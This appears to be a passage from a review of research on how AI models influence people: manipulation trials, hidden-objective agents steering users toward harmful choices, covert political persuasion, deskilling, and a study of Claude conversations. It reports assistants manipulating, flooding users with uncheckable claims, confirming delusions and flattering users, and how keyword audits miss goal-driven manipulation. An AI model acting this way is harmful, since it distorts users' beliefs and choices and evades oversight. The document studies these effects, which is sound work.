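Because the cards were one-sided too, the studies measure how much a conversation adds to biased reading material. They don't compare either with balanced information.

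People placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted someone as holding a firmer belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, and as changing sides if they crossed the middle. They then offered people the chance to act, for example by signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser, and to commit part of their bonus payment.

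The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with an assistant by the odds with the cards, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the finance studies, 327 of 502 people (65%) changed sides after talking to the assistant that was told to manipulate, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) after reading the cards. The odds are 327/175 and 153/282, which gives a ratio of 3.44, although the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high with the assistant.

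| Outcome | Assistant | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer belief | Told to manipulate | 4.76 | 1.46 | 1.04* |
| Firmer belief | Goal only | 3.53 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Changed sides | Told to manipulate | 3.44 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Changed sides | Goal only | 3.05 | 1.83 | 0.79* |
| Signed or sought advice | Told to manipulate | 1.20* | 1.34 | 1.07* |
| Signed or sought advice | Goal only | 1.16* | 1.25 | 1.05* |
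| Committed money | Told to manipulate | 1.52 | 1.25* | 1.16* |
| Committed money | Goal only | 1.38 | 1.25* | 1.02* |

An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, so it may be due to chance.

The assistant affected beliefs more than actions. Its effect on beliefs was large in finance, moderate in policy and inconsistent in health, where the goal-only version was worse than the cards at making people more confident in their choice.

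The supplement cards may partly explain the health results. They looked like reviews from other users and were more persuasive than the cards on policy or investments, so the assistant had less room to improve on them. Another possible reason is that people found the assistant more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because the model's built-in safeguards made it cautious. Evaluators would have concluded that this model had little influence if they had tested only the supplements, but would have been alarmed if they had tested only the funds.

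Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action, even though their beliefs became firmer less often.

In the policy studies, the researchers also had an AI judge look for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the assistant that was told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the goal-only version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds or got them to act. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while maligning a group or casting doubt on other sources was associated with more. An assistant may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting, so this does not prove that guilt backfires. The counts are approximate because the judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples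 but only 57% on difficult ones.

### Steering people towards a worse option

DeepMind's studies could not show that the assistant led anyone to a bad decision, because neither imaginary fund was plainly better than the other. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used problems with four options, one best and three harmful. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The harmful options for purchases were a product that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but a continuing subscription. For emotional problems, they were avoiding the issue, venting and self-blame.

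All three agents in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. A neutral agent was instructed to help the user. A second agent had a hidden objective that earned it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology research. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the researchers recorded who moved to a harmful option (a negative shift) or to the best one (a positive shift).

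| Agent | Purchases: negative | Purchases: positive | Emotional: negative | Emotional: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two negative shifts in purchases, which makes little difference to the conclusion.)

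The agent given known tactics did no more harm than the simpler agent. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough by itself to cause the harm, but the simpler agent was also prompted to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply, and most of the tactics were presumably in GPT-4o's training text. The tactics may also have made people suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who used the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the simpler agent. With roughly 40 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect a modest difference in harm.

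In both this trial and DeepMind's studies, most of the effect came from the goal the assistant was given. An evaluator who searches a system prompt for words such as "guilt" or "urgency" could therefore pass an assistant whose prompt contains only an instruction to favour one product. The size of the effect in the trial is less certain, because participants were choosing for an imaginary user and lost nothing by choosing badly.

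### Whether people act on personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether people follow an AI's advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), most of a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

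The researchers also varied the assistant's instructions. Telling it to be more careful or to give more practical suggestions did not reliably change the share of people who followed its advice. Giving it information about the person raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase was small, but the information came from one questionnaire, and an assistant with a long memory would have much more.

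People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following even the advice that would have the most serious consequences or be hardest to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues consider this a sign that people fail to adjust their reliance to the risk. It might also mean the advice was sensible. The researchers had a second model screen every reply and replace any that looked harmful, and on later review only 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful. Without the screen, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

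Following the advice did not make people happier than chatting about hobbies did. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the control group, who chatted about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice reported greater well-being than those who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may follow more advice and also feel better regardless of it.

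The 75.6% is hard to interpret because it relies on people's own accounts. Someone who was already planning to see a doctor can truthfully say that they followed advice to see one. Others may misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want. The control group's 59.5% gives some idea of how readily people say they followed advice, so the 16-point gap is better evidence of influence than the 75.6% alone. The gap is still imperfect evidence, because career advice and hobby advice are not equally easy to follow.

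A stronger test would randomise the advice itself. For example, researchers could choose at random whether an assistant suggests an earlier bedtime or cutting out caffeine to each person with poor sleep, assuming both are equally reasonable. Weeks later, they would give everyone the same list of actions and ask which they have taken, without mentioning the assistant. If 40% of the bedtime group now go to bed earlier, compared with 30% of the caffeine group, the bedtime suggestion changed the behaviour of about 10% of people. Sleep trackers, appointment records or bank statements could replace some of the questions.

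### How AI persuades people in open debate

Political experiments usually measure opinions immediately after a conversation designed to change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed with people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

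On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

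AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

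Few people can check 37 factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, although a stream of such claims looks like rational persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. An assistant can therefore mislead people without the guilt or flattery that an evaluator might look for, by making more claims than they have time to assess.

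When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in those experiments were paid to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assistant that slipped political arguments into ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified version throughout, and some of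 those then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind on the same issue.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. The 1-point change could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, while the effect of the open conversation was 0.36.

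The chatbot had few opportunities to argue covertly, which explains part of this tenfold difference. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The instruction increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the instruction's average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on those who heard the argument because of the instruction. Adjusting for low exposure roughly doubles the estimate, but the covert arguments were still only about a fifth as effective as the open conversation. They were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation compared with 212.

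Although this attempt was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

### Why covert influence was weak in politics and strong in shopping

In the bookshop experiment, assistants that concealed their persuasion still doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, so secrecy alone cannot explain the weak political result. In a smaller test that supports this, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

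The shoppers had come to choose a book, so the assistant could promote one in every conversation. It described all the options, and most readers had no settled opinion of the titles it was comparing. They also chose straight away, so its influence could fade after an hour and still produce a sale. The political chatbot had to wait for a chance to make its case and argue against a view the person already held, and its effect had to last until the final survey to be measured.

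Personal advice resembles the bookshop more than the political experiment. Someone who asks whether to leave a job has raised the subject, wants a recommendation and may act on it that week. The political result is good evidence that an operator would struggle to change opinions through passing remarks, at least with instructions alone and on one issue. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have put them on guard. The result does little to show that an operator would struggle when it has an interest in the question the user asked. A small political effect can also be harmful, since one point can decide a close election.

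### Financial advice that could leave people better off

An assistant's influence can also benefit people if its advice is better than what they would otherwise rely on. About half of American adults have asked AI about money. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would happen if people followed AI's financial advice for the rest of their lives.

The researchers asked 1,000 adults to write the questions they would ask an assistant about spending, saving and investing. They then simulated people's working lives and retirements, including pay rises, job losses and market crashes. At each age, their software took a question from a respondent in similar circumstances, filled in the simulated person's details and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulated person followed these amounts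 exactly until the next year.

*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that almost all the simulated people who followed the AI's advice had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while around 40% of the people who wrote the questions had less than that. The advice also led nearly all the simulated people to invest in diversified share funds and to reduce their shareholdings after 45, as economists generally recommend. It often covered subjects people had not asked about. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that 83% of replies discussed keeping money easily accessible, though only 6% of people had asked about this.

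The advice had consistent faults. People who followed it would cut spending sharply after losing a job even if they had enough savings to avoid it, let their investments drift with the market instead of restoring the intended mix, and spend their savings too slowly in retirement. Longer, more precise questions written by the researchers reduced some of these problems but did not fix the investment drift.

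The advice people received also depended on how they asked. Questions from women or from people who knew less about finance led to about 4% less wealth at 60, and questions from people who had never asked AI about money led to about 6% less. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical questions and found that the model recommended fewer shares to women. This difference in how the model treated men and women accounted for a third of the gender gap in recommended share funds, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. An assistant can therefore give everyone more options but still help confident users most.

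The simulation shows how much the advice would help someone who followed all of it for decades, which hardly anyone would do. Part of the gain over people's real savings comes from assuming they follow it perfectly. A simple rule from a parent, such as saving a tenth of every pay packet, would also do well if people never broke it. A fairer test would offer real savers either an assistant or another source of advice and compare their savings a few years later.

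Greater wealth also does not fully measure whether the advice served people's own values. The recommendations imply unusual patience, because they give future spending almost as much weight as present spending. Someone who would rather spend more while their children are young could follow the advice and save more than they wanted to. An assistant that asked about such preferences first would leave more of the decision to the user.

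The study tested a general-purpose model that had no instructions to sell anything, but its replies still named products. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that 6% of replies mentioned funds from Vanguard, a large investment company, although fewer than 0.4% of questions mentioned the company. De Silva told Blumberg that such recommendations were reasonable but that developers might have an incentive to promote particular products. A small bias could be expensive. Money that grows at 5% a year for 30 years multiplies by 4.3, but by only 3.7 if a favoured fund charges an extra half a percentage point a year. The saver would lose about 13% of the final sum, more than twice the largest gap the researchers found between groups of users.

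## Measuring lost practice and effort

Someone who follows an assistant's financial advice for thirty years might end up richer but unable to tell when the advice gets worse. Psychologists call letting a tool do mental work you would otherwise do yourself cognitive offloading. It is often sensible, since people who write down a phone number can think about something else. It makes people dependent if they are less capable without the tool than they would have been had they never used it.

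### How the test works

Researchers test for dependence by removing an assistant partway through a series of tasks and then comparing its users with people who never had one. They need the comparison group because a drop in users' scores after the removal might only show that the assistant had been useful.

| Part of the design | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A comparison group that never had help | The last tasks were harder, or everyone was tired by then |
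| Random assignment | People who choose to use AI were weaker to begin with |
| A test of ability before the help starts | The help let weaker people stay in the study when similar people in the other group dropped out |
| The same change of screen for both groups | The disruption put people off, whether or not they had lost any help |
| A button for skipping tasks without penalty | People kept trying and simply got more answers wrong |
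| A delay before the final test | The effect wears off within minutes |

### Three trials with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of this kind, which recruited 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, and the AI group could consult OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. The results below are average shares of those three problems.

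| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10* | 0.07* |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

An asterisk marks the one difference that was not statistically significant.

The first trial probably overstates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach 3 by copying the assistant's answers. The rule therefore removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. If it had removed 26% of both groups, and we make the extreme assumption that the extra people excluded could solve none of the final problems, the AI group's solve rate would have been about 0.75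 and the gap would have vanished.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second trial by giving everyone three easy problems before any help and excluding those who solved none. The two groups' exclusion rates were then similar, at about 12% and 13%. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions people had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the assistant. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

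Losses in the second trial were concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the comparison group's results. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this was not a randomised comparison. The few who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the comparison group's 77%. The assistant is unlikely to have made them better at fractions when they hardly used it, so how people used it probably depended on their skill or determination. This could also explain part of the low score among those who asked for answers. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, but these were a rough measure of ability.

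The reading trial used practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The results suggest that the effect extends beyond arithmetic.

All three trials tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it builds up. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers and skipping let them finish sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel slow, but they did not test this. They also did not include a group with an ordinary answer key, so the harm might come from any source of ready answers.

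The comparison group also practised on problems that many in the AI group had handed over to the AI. Some of the gap may therefore be improvement that the AI group missed rather than ability they lost.

### Students and programmers learning something new

Missed practice is a bigger problem for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. It ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A version that gave hints but withheld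 answers raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did as well on the test as students who had practised without AI. Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

Evidence from schools is growing but still limited. SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, found 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. The reviewers warn against generalising the findings to all American schools. The March edition found that AI often improved students' work while they were using it, but that these gains could weaken or disappear when the students were tested without it.

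Adults learning at work can miss practice too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant that could write the full solution. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which was probably good practice.

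How people used the assistant seemed to matter here as well. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their comparison group from using AI. In two early pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use it did so anyway. The researchers switched recruitment services and checked screen recordings. In other online trials, secret AI use could make the measured loss too large or too small, depending on which group did more of it.

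Learners sometimes prefer an AI tool even though they know they understand less when using it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game with either an AI agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group completed more of the game but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to add features with only the chatbot, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. They reported understanding less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

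These students' choice was their own by Frankfurt's standard, because they knew about the trade-off and accepted it. The Turkish students' approval is weaker evidence that their choice was their own, because they misjudged how much they had learned. An evaluator who asks users whether they are happy to hand a task to an AI assistant should therefore also test whether they know how much learning or practice they have lost.

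### Doctors who use AI to find growths

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

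Doctors were still using the software for examinations on other dates, so the result shows how they worked without AI during a period when they often had it. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

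Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did withdraw the AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

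Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) relies on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost skill and treats it as an early signal that needs further testing.

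### Reliance and automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats competence as the basis of autonomy, because people must be able to understand, plan and exercise self-control to form their own values and act on them. It concludes that relying on AI may weaken critical thinking and memory in some contexts, but that the research is at an early stage. It cites the Polish study as showing a 6% drop, but the rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level.

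The report also cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading appeared to account for the link. The survey cannot show whether heavier AI use or weaker critical thinking came first, since people who dislike working through a problem may use AI more.

The evidence is firmer for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. They may still have been able to spot the mistakes, since automation bias shows only that people do not always use their judgement when an AI is present. The trials that remove the AI test whether people can still use that judgement afterwards.

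People can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. But in another trial, wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training in using AI. The useful skill is knowing when to follow an assistant, and measuring how often people agree with it does not test this skill.

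According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, little access to real conversations, and few studies that follow users over time. The report calls the possible effects on whole societies "highly speculative". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that more usage data would not fill the gap, because companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what those people could do without it. Trials can measure that, but only for small groups.

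### Which skills autonomy needs

People can lose a skill without losing any autonomy. Sailors who rely on GPS and have forgotten how to navigate by the stars still decide where to go. They have lost a fallback for when GPS fails, which is one reason the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015. But they can still check their position against the coastline, and GPS operators don't profit from their choice of port.

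Losing the ability to weigh evidence or form a view would be much worse, because people use it to decide what they want and whom to trust, including whether an assistant still deserves their trust. The earlier case for delegating decisions depends on people being able to take them back. Someone who can no longer tell a good argument from a bad one may still be free to take decisions back but have no basis for deciding when to do so.

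Ordinary skills can serve this purpose. Suppose one of Helen's broadband contracts costs £25 a month for six months and then £38 for eighteen, while another costs £33 throughout. The first looks cheaper but comes to £834 over two years, against £792 for the second. If Helen can't do that sum, or isn't willing to make the effort, she has to accept whatever the assistant tells her about the price.

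Liu and colleagues defend their choice of tasks differently. They accept that people may seem able to leave fractions and reading to tools like calculators, but argue that people cannot learn algebra and critical reasoning without first mastering these basic skills. This is a good reason to worry about children, but it applies less to their own participants, who already had the basic skills, than to the students in Turkey.

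People rely on doctors, newspapers and friends to weigh some of the evidence for them, and autonomy may require only enough judgement to choose advisers sensibly and notice when they fail. A modest fall in average scores might leave most people well above that level.

The reading trial is the most relevant to judgement so far, because participants had to work out what a text meant. The debugging result is also relevant, since programmers need that skill to catch an assistant's mistakes, but it covers only one software library. The colonoscopy studies matter greatly to patients but provide little evidence about whether doctors govern their own lives. None of these studies tested whether people who had used an assistant later formed less well-founded views about something that mattered to them.

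Researchers could test that by giving people questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether a supplement works, for a month. They would randomly assign each person an assistant that gives a verdict, an ordinary search engine or no help. A week after the help ended, everyone would judge a new question from a mix of sound and flawed studies. The researchers would count the flaws each person found and record how long they kept looking. Comparing the assistant and search engine groups would show whether assistants do more harm than ordinary search. Paying participants for accurate answers would show whether they still give up early when it costs them money.

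## Measuring handed-over judgement and emotional reliance

People can keep all their skills and still let an assistant decide for them. Someone might ask it whether their partner is manipulative, accept the answer and send the break-up message it writes, although they could have judged the relationship and written the message themselves. A trial that takes the assistant away would miss this, because it only tests what people can do alone. Researchers have to study real conversations to find out how often people hand over such judgements.

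*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead them to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It could get the facts right but press them to put the economy first when they care more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time.

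Under this definition, people who defer to an assistant or lose a skill are disempowered only if their beliefs, judgements or actions suffer. It is broader than most of the standards of autonomy described earlier because it requires people to have the facts right. If an assistant mistakenly told Helen the wrong cancellation fee, nobody would have deceived her, so she could still meet Dworkin's standard, but Sharma and colleagues would count her as disempowered.

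A conversation rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that the conversation distorts the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated the risk of each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
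| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

The ratings for beliefs depend mainly on what the assistant does, but the ratings for value judgements and actions depend largely on the user. A high rating for actions therefore does not show that the assistant gave bad advice.

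Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that might increase the risk: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. None of these is disempowering by itself; most people treat doctors as authorities, for example. But disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations where these factors were more severe.

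### How an automated rater scored the conversations

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential was rarer for value judgements and actions, but each rate was above 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability.

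The rates differed widely between topics. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. If only the overall rate is reported, an assistant could look safer just because many programmers use it.

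More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter a great deal when the cases being counted are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 had removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the comparisons between topics are probably more reliable than any single figure.

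When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and rarely by making things up. Some users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In conversations about relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It also wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

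Users generally asked for these verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to them. People can hand over their judgement in this way without anyone steering them towards an outcome set in advance, so an audit that checks only for hidden sponsors or manipulative instructions would miss such cases.

### From a small rate to a large number of people

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, about 76,000 of these would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

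The number of people depends on how often the same users have such conversations. Suppose 100 million people each have one conversation a day. If the same 76,000 people have the severe conversations every day, the total for the year is still 76,000 people. If the severe conversations instead occur at random, the share of people who have at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00076)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.24

or about 24 million people. The true number would probably lie somewhere between these, because delusions and crises often last for weeks or months. The study cannot narrow the range, since it examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next. Other assistants may also have higher or lower rates than Claude.

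### Potential, harm and regret

An interaction can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows more than the patient. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient may get exactly the treatment they want. Similarly, an apology drafted by Claude may express the sender's feelings better than the sender could.

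The researchers therefore looked for signs that people had been affected. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have acted against their own values. The researchers found no such cases for value judgements.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, telling Claude, for example, "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". By Christman's standard, their regret is good evidence that the choice was not their own, because they rejected it after thinking about how they came to make it. Most people who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money.

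Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. But the rates could also overstate Claude's influence, because a transcript cannot show what someone would have believed or done without Claude. People who think they are being followed may have thought so before they used it, and many people regret break-up messages they wrote without help.

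### Rising rates and higher approval

To look for changes over time, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause is unclear. The increase roughly coincided with the release of the Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 models, but it continued for several months. More people were discussing high-risk topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Better models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people sent feedback about mistakes and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

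Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Approval was below average only when people had acted against their values or made judgements that did not reflect them, and users expressed regret in many of these conversations. A developer who trains on approval could therefore reward disempowering replies until users notice the problem. Anthropic's own training may not strongly reward them. When the researchers used a standard Anthropic scoring model to choose between replies, the chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply.

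Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. However, the company published unflattering results about its product, and the researchers released their rating instructions so others can test different assistants.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can test whether an assistant's agreement changes what people think and intend to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with advice from people. The researchers found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

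They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. The table compares the people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

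| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
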